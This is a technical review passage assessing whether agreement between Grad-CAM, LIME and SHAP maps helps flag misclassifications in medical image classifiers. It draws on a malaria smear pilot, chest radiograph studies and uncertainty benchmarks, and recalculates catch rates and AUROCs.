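Bitew and colleagues provided the counts needed to calculate a catch rate for TRACE-Mal, their malaria prototype. They ran Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on 2,847 small images and reported the classifier's accuracy at each level of support from the three maps. Accuracy rose with support, but a flag based on this result would miss most errors. They also measured support against an expert's annotation, which a clinic would not have.

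### The TRACE-Mal pilot

A thick smear is a drop of blood spread so that many parasites lie in one microscope field. The species matters because *Plasmodium falciparum* can quickly become life-threatening, while treating *P. vivax* requires an additional drug to clear dormant parasites from the liver. Bitew and colleagues cut 2,847 crops from 250 smear images in the public Lacuna Malaria Datasets. Of these, 1,624 showed *P. falciparum* and 489 showed *P. vivax*. The other 734 were mostly white blood cells and background without parasites.

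Six convolutional networks classified each crop, and the software averaged their probabilities. This ensemble recognised 86% of the *P. falciparum* crops and 74% of the *P. vivax* crops. The Grad-CAM map was an average over the six networks. The SHAP maps came from DeepSHAP, an estimator that passes contributions back through a network layer by layer.

A map supports a prediction if its top quarter has an IoU of at least 0.50 with the annotated box around the parasite. Bitew and colleagues sorted the crops into six groups, or strata, by which maps supported the prediction. The counts in the last column below are calculated from their rounded accuracies, so a count could be off by one.

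| Maps that support the prediction | Crops | Accuracy | Wrong predictions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 712 | 89.5% | 75 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 543 | 86.8% | 72 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 489 | 84.5% | 76 |
| LIME and SHAP | 240 | 78.8% | 51 |
| Only one | 612 | 81.0% | 116 |
| None | 251 | 73.8% | 66 |

Accuracy rose with the number of supporting maps, from 73.8% with none to 81.0% with one, 84.4% with two (three strata combined) and 89.5% with three. Predictions with at least two supporting maps were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the rest, a gap of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.1). The gap stayed between 5.6 and 8.9 points when Bitew and colleagues varied the IoU threshold and the share of pixels kept.

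### The rebuilt table

Bitew and colleagues do not report a catch rate or a false alarm rate, but both follow from the strata. Suppose the software flags every crop with fewer than two supporting maps:

| Calculated from the strata | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 182 | 681 | 863 |
| Not flagged | 274 | 1,710 | 1,984 |
| Total | 456 | 2,391 | 2,847 |

This flag would catch 40% of the wrong predictions, but it would also flag 28% of the correct ones. About 21% of the flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 16% of all predictions. Flagging the same number of crops (863) at random would catch about 138 errors, 44 fewer than this flag.

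A stricter or looser rule moves the numbers without making the flag much more informative:

| Flag a crop if (all calculated) | Review rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map supports the prediction | 9% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| Fewer than two maps do | 30% | 40% | 28% | 21% |
| Fewer than three maps do | 75% | 84% | 73% | 18% |

Even the loosest rule leaves 75 errors unflagged. These make up about one in ten of the predictions that all three maps support.

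The number of supporting maps can also serve as a score. In random pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one has more supporting maps in 43% of pairs and the same number in 30%. Counting ties as one half gives a failure-detection AUROC of about 0.58. In the same pilot, the ensemble's confidence reached 0.812, and combining it with the number of supporting maps gave 0.836.

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, object to judging an error flag by one or two rates. A flag can have a high catch rate because it flags nearly everything, or a low false alarm rate because it flags nearly nothing. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only if the flag does well on all four cells of the table. With $TP$ for flagged errors, $FP$ for false alarms, $FN$ for missed errors and $TN$ for unflagged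 right predictions, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect flag scores 1 and a random one about 0. All three malaria rules score about 0.09. Johnsen and colleagues obtained 0.48 with a detector that uses a network's internal activity instead of its explanations. Their network classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, and the detector flagged 2.6% of 1,000 test images. Those figures imply that the detector caught roughly half of the errors and that about half of the images it flagged were misclassified. Digits are much easier to classify than thick smears, so the comparison is only rough.

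The review burden looks heavier per smear than per crop. The test images had about 11 crops each. If 30% of crops are flagged and the flags are independent, 98% of images would have at least one flag. Under the strictest rule, about 64% still would. A technician would therefore have to check individual crops, because flagging whole images would hardly narrow the search. The flags also can't catch parasites that the detector misses, because those parasites never reach the classifier.

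### Support from the box and conflict between maps

The pilot's measure of support compares each map with the annotated box, whereas a conflict check compares the maps with each other. Two maps can coincide even when both miss the parasite, as noted earlier, and they can also conflict when both match the box. Suppose the box and both maps each cover a quarter of the crop. If each map has an IoU of 0.50 with the box, it covers two thirds of the box. The area the maps share might be only a third of the box's area, which gives them an IoU of 0.20 with each other. That prediction would count as supported in the pilot, but a conflict check with a cut-off of 0.3 would flag it.

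Bitew and colleagues computed the IoU between maps, which a clinic could measure. They report only the mean over all crops, 0.58, and do not compare right predictions with wrong ones. They therefore leave untested whether the maps in their data disagree more when the prediction is wrong, although the released code should make this easy to test.

The strata also give reason to doubt that all three methods are needed. When LIME and SHAP supported a prediction and Grad-CAM did not, accuracy was 78.8%, lower than when only one map of any kind supported it. A simpler rule would ignore LIME and SHAP and flag a crop whenever Grad-CAM misses the box. This rule's exact performance is unknown because Bitew and colleagues do not say which method gave the support in the single-map stratum. If accuracy in that stratum does not depend on the method, between 21% and 24% of the predictions it flagged would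 be wrong, at least as high a share as with the rule based on all three maps. The association with accuracy could therefore come largely from where the Grad-CAM map lies rather than from agreement between methods.

A clinic might replace the annotators' box with one drawn by its own detector, but the flag would then also depend on the detector's mistakes. The pilot did not test this. Bitew and colleagues tested an additional criterion that needs no annotator. Software located the parasite's chromatin (its nuclear material) and pigment by colour, and a map had to cover more than 30% of that area. Adding this to the box criterion increased the gap to 8.6 points (interval 4.1 to 13.1). They do not report the gap for the colour criterion alone.

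Overlap with an annotation is also a doubtful guide to correctness in other images. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* compared three networks on 384 radiographs with tumours. Grad-CAM maps from the best classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, met the overlap criterion on only 23.7% of the images, compared with 77.9% for MobileNetV3-Large. A rule that flagged every map without sufficient overlap would send about three quarters of the better network's tumour images for review, and under a quarter of the weaker network's. These figures compare networks, so overlap could still separate right from wrong predictions within each one. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from brain tumour scans and recommend measuring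 overlap with the lesion separately from the model's reliance on the lesion.

### Inconsistencies in the malaria figures

The strata include every crop in the pilot. The ensemble was trained on 1,708 of them, and Bitew and colleagues used another 456 for tuning, which leaves 683 crops from 60 images that the system had not seen. About three quarters of the crops in the rebuilt table were therefore used to build the system. A network's errors on its training images may differ in number and kind from its errors on new patients.

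Bitew and colleagues address this with a second analysis, which they say uses only the 60 test images. They resample whole images because crops from one smear resemble each other. The gap is again 7.3 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 11.8. That interval is too narrow for 683 crops. If the test crops fall into the two groups in the same proportions as the full set, ordinary sampling error alone would give an interval of about 0.9 to 13.7, before allowing for the similarity between crops.

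The results by species are harder to explain. The gap is 8.4 points for *P. vivax* (interval 2.1 to 14.8) and 6.2 points for *P. falciparum* (interval 1.9 to 10.5), and these figures are identical in the crop-level and image-level analyses. The full set has 489 *P. vivax* crops, but the test set has only 117. With 117 crops, the interval should extend about 17 points on either side of the gap, which would easily include zero.

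At least part of the second analysis used all 2,847 crops. On these, a test for a rising trend in accuracy gave a statistic of 38.6. Bitew and colleagues divided this by 1.43 to allow for similar crops within an image, and report the resulting 27.0 alongside the test-set results. The same trend in 683 crops would give about 6.5 after the same correction. A value that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but it is much weaker evidence than 27.0.

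The 412 background crops cause a separate problem. They contain no parasite, so they should have no parasite box for a map to overlap, and all of them should be in the stratum without support. That stratum has only 251 crops, so at least 161 background crops must have had some other reference region, which the article does not describe. The ensemble was right on 91% of negative crops, so their placement could affect the accuracy of whole strata, but it would not affect the gaps within each species.

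The random-map baseline of 0.25 is too high for maps of this size, and it is also hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM's mean IoU of 0.76. A map that covers 25% of the crop can reach 0.76 only if the box covers between 19% and 33% of the crop, but the baseline would require a box that covers the whole crop. Unless the baseline came from a constant map, at least one of the figures is wrong or the software did not process the maps as described.

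LIME also adds noise. Bitew and colleagues used 100 masked copies per explanation rather than 1,000, a common default, which would make the sampling error about three times as large. They did not measure this error by running LIME twice on the same crop, and they acknowledge that some of the disagreement may reflect unstable explanations. Such noise usually weakens an association, so a more careful test could also find a stronger link between support and accuracy.

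TRACE-Mal also uses overlap between maps to detect infections with both species. It labels a crop as mixed or indeterminate if the probabilities of the two species differ by less than 0.12 and the maps for the two leading classes have an IoU of at least 0.40. This rule found 27 of 44 artificial mixed cases, which Bitew and colleagues made by blending pictures of the two species. A version without the overlap condition found 4. The two versions must have differed in some other way that explains the improvement, such as the margin between the probabilities, because adding a condition to a rule cannot increase the number of cases that meet it.

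### The opposite pattern in text classifiers

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* made the comparison missing from the malaria pilot, but with text instead of medical images. It used four collections of short texts, each with two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The explanation methods were Integrated Gradients, gradient-based SHAP, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, from which DeepSHAP derives. The study left out LIME because of the computation required.

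The researchers counted how often the network classified each text correctly over five rounds of training. They measured agreement as the Pearson correlation between two methods' word scores, averaged over all pairs of methods. If the conflict flag worked, agreement would be highest in the first column below and lowest in the last.

| Texts | Right in all 5 rounds | Right in 2 or 3 | Right in none |
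|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Questions (TREC) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

In three of the four collections, the methods agreed less on texts the network always got right than on those it always got wrong. In the fourth, the difference was 0.01. A flag for low agreement would probably have selected correct predictions at a higher rate than wrong ones, with a failure-detection AUROC below 0.5. The exact AUROC is unknown because the published averages do not show how far the groups overlap.

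The proposed explanation is that easy texts contain redundant evidence. If a review praises the acting, the plot and the music, removing one phrase hardly changes the classifier's output. Gradients are then small, and the methods can divide the credit among the phrases in many ways. In an ambiguous text, a small change to a decisive word can alter the output, so the methods are more likely to identify the same word. Measurements inside the networks showed that the output was less sensitive to small changes where confidence was high, which fits this explanation. The same could be true of a radiograph with several clear signs of one disease. If so, the methods would often disagree on easy cases, which make up most of a clinic's work.

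The pattern also depends on how the developers train the network. When they added a penalty that kept the internal representation of each word close to the original word, agreement rose in every group. On the film review sentences, agreement was then 0.57 for texts the network always classified correctly and 0.55 for texts it always got wrong, a small difference in the direction required for a flag. On the questions, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. On the other two collections, agreement was still higher for the texts that were always wrong. So a developer cannot know the direction of the effect without measuring it on the network in use.

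The five methods shared no important words on the medical abstract described earlier, which seemed to be a case of methods disagreeing where the evidence was weak. The four text collections are stronger evidence against the premise than this single example is for it. But text collections are only indirect evidence about medical images, where the maps and networks are different.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a reason the results could vary so much. It argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods measure the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering the input. Grad-CAM, LIME and DeepSHAP do not meet this condition, so they could disagree on any crop, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The paper advises developers to check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail before drawing any conclusion from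 a disagreement.

### Conflict in tables of clinical data

In classifiers for tabular patient data, researchers have measured disagreement between explanation methods without separating correct predictions from wrong ones. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compares the five most important features from LIME and SHAP for each combination of model and disease stage. This comparison can raise or lower trust in a biomarker, but it cannot identify a misclassified patient because it is not made for individual patients.

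Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, look for contradictions between explanations of similar cases. Each explanation is a rule, such as "if this value is below 10, the tumour is benign", and two rules contradict each other if they cover some of the same cases but predict different classes. On six public datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on diabetes, narrowing the rules that were too general removed about 11% of the measured contradiction on average and left the rules about as accurate as before. They treat the contradictions as uncertainty about which explanation is correct and note that a model can perform well despite them. They compare rules from a single explanation method, so their study does not directly test a two-method check.

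### Errors and single maps

A single map in the wrong place may be a better warning than two maps in conflict. *Classification of Cardiomyopathies from MR Cine Images Using Convolutional Neural Network*, a study of heart muscle disease on moving MRI pictures, reports an inspection of the maps for right and wrong predictions. Among 1,178 correct predictions, 19 had a map whose highlighting lay outside the heart. Among 22 errors, the inspectors attributed 11 to highlighting outside the heart. If a flag meant "the map is off the heart", the table would be:

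| Calculated from the published counts | Prediction wrong | Prediction right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map off the heart | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| No such finding | 11 | 1,159 | 1,170 |
| Total | 22 | 1,178 | 1,200 |

The flag caught 50% of the wrong predictions and was falsely raised on 1.6% of the correct ones. Of the flagged predictions, 37% were wrong, compared with 1.8% of all predictions. The Matthews coefficient was 0.42. Five of the errors the flag missed involved a structure outside the heart or no visible heart structure. If these also count as flagged, the catch rate rises to 73%.

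These figures are probably too favourable. The inspectors seem to have known which predictions were wrong, and they were looking for causes of error in one group and for inappropriate maps in the other. The catch rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 69% based on 22 errors. However, the reference region here is the heart, which a clinic can locate without knowing the diagnosis. The same is true of the chest region that Chapagai and colleagues used to score single maps at several hospitals. Drawing a box around a parasite, by contrast, requires first deciding that there is a parasite.

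Outside medicine, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used saliency maps to predict when a driving model would fail. This worked better than an earlier failure predictor in a preliminary comparison, but conditions differed too much to compare it with a method based on the model's uncertainty. The paper did not examine disagreement between maps.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compared two networks trained to distinguish birds from dogs, one with correct labels and one with the labels of 10% of the training images swapped. For every explanation method tested, the two networks produced similar maps for the mislabelled images, with a structural similarity index between 0.73 and 0.99. In an accompanying experiment, people judging the model relied overwhelmingly on its predicted labels and made little use of the maps. The study used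 mislabelled training images, which differ from wrong predictions on new patients. But if each method's map stays nearly the same when the label is wrong, the agreement between the two methods' maps will usually stay nearly the same too, and a conflict check would have little to detect.

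## Whether conflict adds to the model's own confidence

A classifier's confidence is available for every prediction without extra computation. In the malaria pilot, confidence detected failures with an AUROC of 0.812, compared with only about 0.58 for the number of supporting maps. A check that requires a second explanation is worth running only if it finds errors that confidence misses.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong and a clinic has time to review 200. Reviewing the 200 least confident predictions finds 55 errors. A conflict check finds 40 errors on its own, but if 35 of these are among the 55, only five are new. The check also adds false alarms to the workload. A fair comparison therefore keeps the number of reviews at 200 and counts the errors found with and without the conflict score.

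Simple arithmetic shows how little a weak signal can add. Let $z(A)$ be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $A$. If two scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong predictions, and are independent within each group, their best combination has an AUROC $A$ that satisfies

$$z(A)^2 = z(A_1)^2 + z(A_2)^2$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the AUROCs of the separate scores. If confidence has an AUROC of 0.65, an independent second score of 0.58 raises it to about 0.67. A second score of 0.52 raises it by only 0.001.

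A neural network can be overconfident, as proponents of the check point out, and still rank its predictions well. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two models that made identical predictions. The first model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, and the second's was 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, yet both had a failure-detection AUROC of 0.82. A clinic using the second model would only need a higher confidence cut-off for review.

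### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues directly measured what an explanation map adds beyond the model's own confidence, although they tested where a single map falls, not whether two maps conflict. They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on NIH radiographs and evaluated both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made one decision per finding on each radiograph, covering 12 findings at NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford, for a total of 303,768 decisions.

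Their measure of confidence is the decision margin, the distance between the network's probability $p$ for a finding and the threshold $t$ for that finding:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a probability of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, the margin $m$ is 0.54 and the network classifies the finding as positive. The confidence score is the absolute value of $m$. It is more useful here than the probability alone because each finding has its own threshold, so 0.30 can be a clear positive for a rare finding and a clear negative for a common one.

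For the explanation, they used anatomical enrichment, described earlier in words. Let $L(u)$ be the positive highlighting at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ the whole image and $R$ the chest region. Then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

Dividing by the region's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. To define this region, a separate network outlines the lungs and heart, and the software draws a convex boundary around them, extends it into the lower corners where fluid collects, and widens it slightly. On average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal lay inside the region.

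Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues specified the hypothesis that $E$ would improve error detection at new hospitals when added to confidence. They split the NIH test patients at random into two halves. On one half they fitted a logistic model that predicts whether a decision is right:

$$s = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1\hat m + \gamma_2\hat g + \gamma_3\hat E)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability, and a hat marks a score rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score $g$ is the difference between the network's outputs for the radiograph and its mirror image, a simple form of test-time augmentation. They fitted the same model without $E$, then compared the two models on the other half of the NIH patients and at the new sites.

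### Results for positive calls

The table shows failure-detection AUROCs for positive calls, where an error is a false positive. The last column shows the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to the margin and the mirror comparison, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Network and site | Positive calls (wrong) | Margin | Mirror | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
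| DenseNet, NIH | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| ViT, NIH | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| ViT, Stanford | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
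| ViT, Hanoi | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

Enrichment was close to chance everywhere except for the DenseNet in Hanoi. The highest upper confidence limit for any gain was 0.0104, so the data rule out an improvement above 0.011 for either network at any site. The margin predicted errors only modestly well, so enrichment had plenty of room to help, which makes the result more informative.

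Most incorrect predictions had anatomically plausible maps. The DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect predictions, and fewer than 3% of its predictions had enrichment below 1. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) likewise warn hospital teams that a plausible heatmap can accompany an incorrect prediction.

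A clinic could also use the scores to decide which positive calls to accept. If it kept the half of the DenseNet's Hanoi calls with the highest enrichment, the share of wrong calls would fall from 56.6% to 50.3%. Keeping the half with the largest margin would lower it to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment would raise the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### The reversal in Hanoi

At NIH, among DenseNet calls with the same margin and mirror difference, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the logistic model gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, calls with more concentrated maps were more often right, but the NIH model still ranked them lower when everything else was equal. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.646 in Hanoi, compared with 0.669 without enrichment and 0.685 for the margin alone.

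A different explanation method would not have avoided the problem, since LIME and SHAP showed the same change. On samples of up to 500 radiographs per site, the AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose a network makes 100 positive calls for an enlarged heart, all with enrichment 1.9, and 100 for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), all with enrichment 1.4. Within each finding, enrichment can't separate right calls from wrong ones because it never varies. If 60 of the heart calls and 40 of the infiltration calls are right, the pooled AUROC of enrichment is 0.60. At a hospital where 40 of the heart calls and 60 of the infiltration calls are right, it is 0.40.

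The Hanoi data contain a real example of this. The DenseNet made 195 positive calls for infiltration, but only 58 radiographs had the finding, so at least 137 of the calls were wrong. Infiltration therefore accounts for at least 21% of the wrong calls in Hanoi and at most 12% of the right ones. Its median enrichment was 1.33, compared with 1.59 overall, and this alone would make low enrichment look like a sign of error.

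When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the signal nearly vanished. The median AUROC of DenseNet enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. DenseNet enrichment exceeded chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did so in 14. ViT enrichment exceeded chance in none of 23 combinations, while the margin did so in 18.

They also mention differences in labels and in how the hospitals take radiographs. Some of the model's apparent errors at NIH are probably labeling errors. The maps for these calls would resemble those for correct calls, which could make concentrated maps look less reliable at NIH than they are. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on the labels. All the Hanoi radiographs were taken with the beam passing from back to front, whereas 38% of the NIH radiographs were taken from front to back.

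### What local refitting recovered

In a further, unplanned analysis, Chapagai and colleagues refitted the model on labelled cases from each site. In Hanoi, the weight of enrichment changed from −0.071 to +0.348, which corrected its direction, but the gain over the margin alone was still only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. The formula above would predict a gain of about 0.03 if the margin (0.685) and enrichment (0.618) were independent, or about 0.02 if their correlation were 0.15, the largest in the study for positive calls. Refitting did not clearly improve the detection of wrong positive calls for either network at any site.

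Enrichment did help with missed findings, where the network makes a negative call and the patient has the disease. For the DenseNet, its AUROC on negative calls was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are well below 0.5, which means that missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the missed findings as near misses, in which the network found evidence in the chest but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin already identifies most near misses, with an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.842 on the DenseNet's negative calls.

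With the NIH weights, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by at most 0.0076. Local weights raised the gain to 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the ViT at Stanford, and to 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. The DenseNet's local weights were strongly negative at both sites (−0.50 and −0.71), compared with −0.01 at NIH, so a hospital could not have taken them from elsewhere. It would need its own diagnosed cases, which Chapagai and colleagues think are better used to re-tune the thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, the NIH threshold caused the DenseNet to miss nearly all cases of edema, and a lower threshold would address such misses directly.

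### What carries over to conflict between methods

Chapagai and colleagues did not test conflict between explanation methods, which they list as a limitation. They say that disagreement between methods, which was large in their data, might behave differently from enrichment. Two maps can have the same enrichment even when they highlight opposite lungs. The upper limit of 0.011 therefore applies to enrichment and does not limit how much a conflict score could add.

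The problem with the mix of findings does carry over, because it can affect any score whose typical value differs between findings. A coarse map and a pixel-level map can overlap well on an enlarged heart but have an IoU of only about 0.2 on a small nodule that both mark correctly. If the heart calls are mostly right at one hospital and mostly wrong at another, low agreement could be associated with errors at the first and with correct calls at the second. A developer can check for this by computing the AUROC separately for each finding.

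A conflict score for these networks would also have to improve on their margins, which had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM map only spreads the class score over the image, which is a further reason to doubt that a conflict score would help for that network. But the location of the evidence was nearly unrelated to the margin on positive calls, so a conflict score could in principle add information that the margin lacks.

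The malaria pilot's gain of 0.024 is larger than any gain for positive calls in the chest study, but it is hard to explain. An independent score with an AUROC of 0.58 would raise the AUROC from 0.812 to only 0.818 under the formula above. Reaching the reported 0.836 would take a second score with an AUROC of about 0.66. The formula is rough for a score with only four possible values, and the combined model may have fitted chance patterns in the crops. Even if the gain is real, it would not be available for a new patient, because the support score relied on a box drawn by an annotator.

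In *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases a human should read. They used one dataset, which avoids the change of hospital that caused the reversal in Hanoi, but Chapagai and colleagues still describe the gains as marginal. This evidence is again only indirect, because explanation quality is a different measure from conflict.

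### Test-time augmentation

Other signals can be used for the same purpose without an explanation method. In test-time augmentation, the software makes altered copies of an image, for example by mirroring or rotating it, and runs the classifier on each. The average prediction can replace the original one, and the spread of the predictions can serve as a warning.

The mirror comparison in the chest study is the smallest version, with one altered copy. Its AUROC for positive calls ranged from 0.489 to 0.616, and it matched the margin only for the DenseNet at Stanford. Adding it to the margin raised the AUROC there from 0.607 to 0.625 but lowered it in Hanoi from 0.685 to 0.669. Training included mirrored radiographs for both networks, which may have made their outputs similar for an image and its mirrored copy whether or not the diagnosis was right.

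Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image assumes that the average stays close to the prediction for the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and that averaging can make medical classifiers worse. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) uses the changes in the prediction as a risk score. It groups chest radiographs by how sensitive the prediction is to augmentation and compares diagnostic performance between the groups for four findings. This method aims to find errors made with high confidence, which is also the best argument for a conflict check, and it needs only a few classifier runs.

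### Benchmarks of uncertainty estimates

Researchers have proposed many replacements for plain confidence, but most have not done better in large comparisons. On general images, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that the simplest score, the network's highest class probability, worked best overall. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical datasets, including chest radiographs, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, and found that none consistently beat the highest class probability. They aimed to test errors on the kind of image each network was trained for, although in one dataset, of bowel tissue, the training and test images came from different clinical centres.

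*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested nine scores on images from new hospitals, damaged images and unfamiliar kinds of lesion. For chest radiographs, it pooled three public collections and held out either the NIH or the Stanford images as a new site. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent, averaged over three training runs; lower is better.

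| Score (chest radiographs) | Familiar sites | Damaged images | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Highest probability with Monte Carlo dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Confidence score of DeVries and colleagues | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepGamblers abstention score | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages several runs. It gave the best overall results in the benchmark, but its advantage at new sites was only one point, while plain confidence got eight points worse there. On skin lesions, the published scores were the same with and without it.

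Some of the competing scores are hardly different from confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, it ranks predictions in the same order as the highest probability, which is why the two have identical results on the skin lesions and lung nodules.

Bungert and colleagues also found reversals like the one in Hanoi. The score from DeVries and colleagues performed best on skin images from one new hospital but poorly on those from another. Monte Carlo dropout helped on brightened chest radiographs but hurt on darkened ones. Bungert and colleagues conclude that no current score is reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use. Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Failure detection in biomedical image classification under realistic distribution shifts*, and Chapagai and colleagues cite it for the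 same conclusion, that nothing consistently outperforms simple baselines.

### Ensembles and computing cost

Of the alternatives to a conflict check, the spread of predictions across several networks is the most similar in concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* compared one network's confidence with the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction on the same test images. It scored each by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is high when accuracy stays high as the clinic accepts more cases. On familiar images, the ensemble's entropy scored 0.996 and the single network's confidence scored 0.994. On images of a different resolution, where the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.723, the scores were 0.786 and 0.779.

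Part of such a small gain may come from better accuracy rather than better error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an ensemble is usually more accurate than one network, and that greater accuracy alone improves this type of curve. The extra accuracy would still be useful to a clinic, but a second explanation map doesn't provide it because it leaves the prediction unchanged.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on signals such as brain recordings, notes that a few networks are enough for a useful ensemble. Predictions therefore take less computation than with Monte Carlo dropout, but the developer has to train and store every network. The table below gives estimated extra times per image, based on the 21 milliseconds that a ResNet-18 took on an ordinary processor in the malaria timing study. The estimates assume that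 one gradient computation takes as long as three runs of the network.

| Signal | Extra training | Extra work per image | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | None | None | None |
| Mirror comparison | None | 1 run | 0.02 s |
| Ensemble of 5 | 4 networks | 4 runs | 0.08 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | None, if the network has dropout layers | 20 runs | 0.4 s |
| Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients | None | 20 to 300 gradient computations | 1.3 to 19 s |
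| Grad-CAM with LIME | None | 1,000 runs | 21 s |

A graphics processor shortens all these times but leaves their ratios roughly the same. LIME needs about 250 times as many extra runs as the ensemble. A conflict check has one practical advantage here, since a hospital with a single trained network can run it without training anything else.

### Learned deferral

A developer can also train software to decide when to hand a case to a human. ConfidNet is a small network that reads the classifier's internal features and estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier itself with an extra option to abstain. These methods can learn patterns that plain confidence misses, but the patterns may not hold on other data. On familiar lung nodule cases, the DeepGamblers abstention score had a risk-coverage area of 4.94, compared with 6.69 for plain confidence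 (lower is better). On unfamiliar types of nodule, it did worse than confidence, with 15.0 compared with 12.1. On chest radiographs, it was worse than confidence in every setting.

TRUECAM, which identifies lung cancer subtypes on tissue slides, leaves difficult slides to a pathologist. According to Technology Networks' *New framework renders AI trustworthy for cancer subtyping*, TRUECAM's error rates reliably met preset targets, and it worked on datasets beyond lung cancer. Chao Yan, a lead author, attributes much of the improvement to removing ambiguous and normal patches, which often make up most of a slide. The same account appears on VUMC News, the news site of Yan's institution, so it is not an independent assessment.

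An error target still depends on local data. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) show that statistical guarantees for medical image classifiers hold with a calibration set of any size, but that their practical usefulness depends heavily on that size. Large calibration sets are often hard to obtain in medicine. A conflict check tuned to a target catch rate has the same problem.

### Errors made with high confidence

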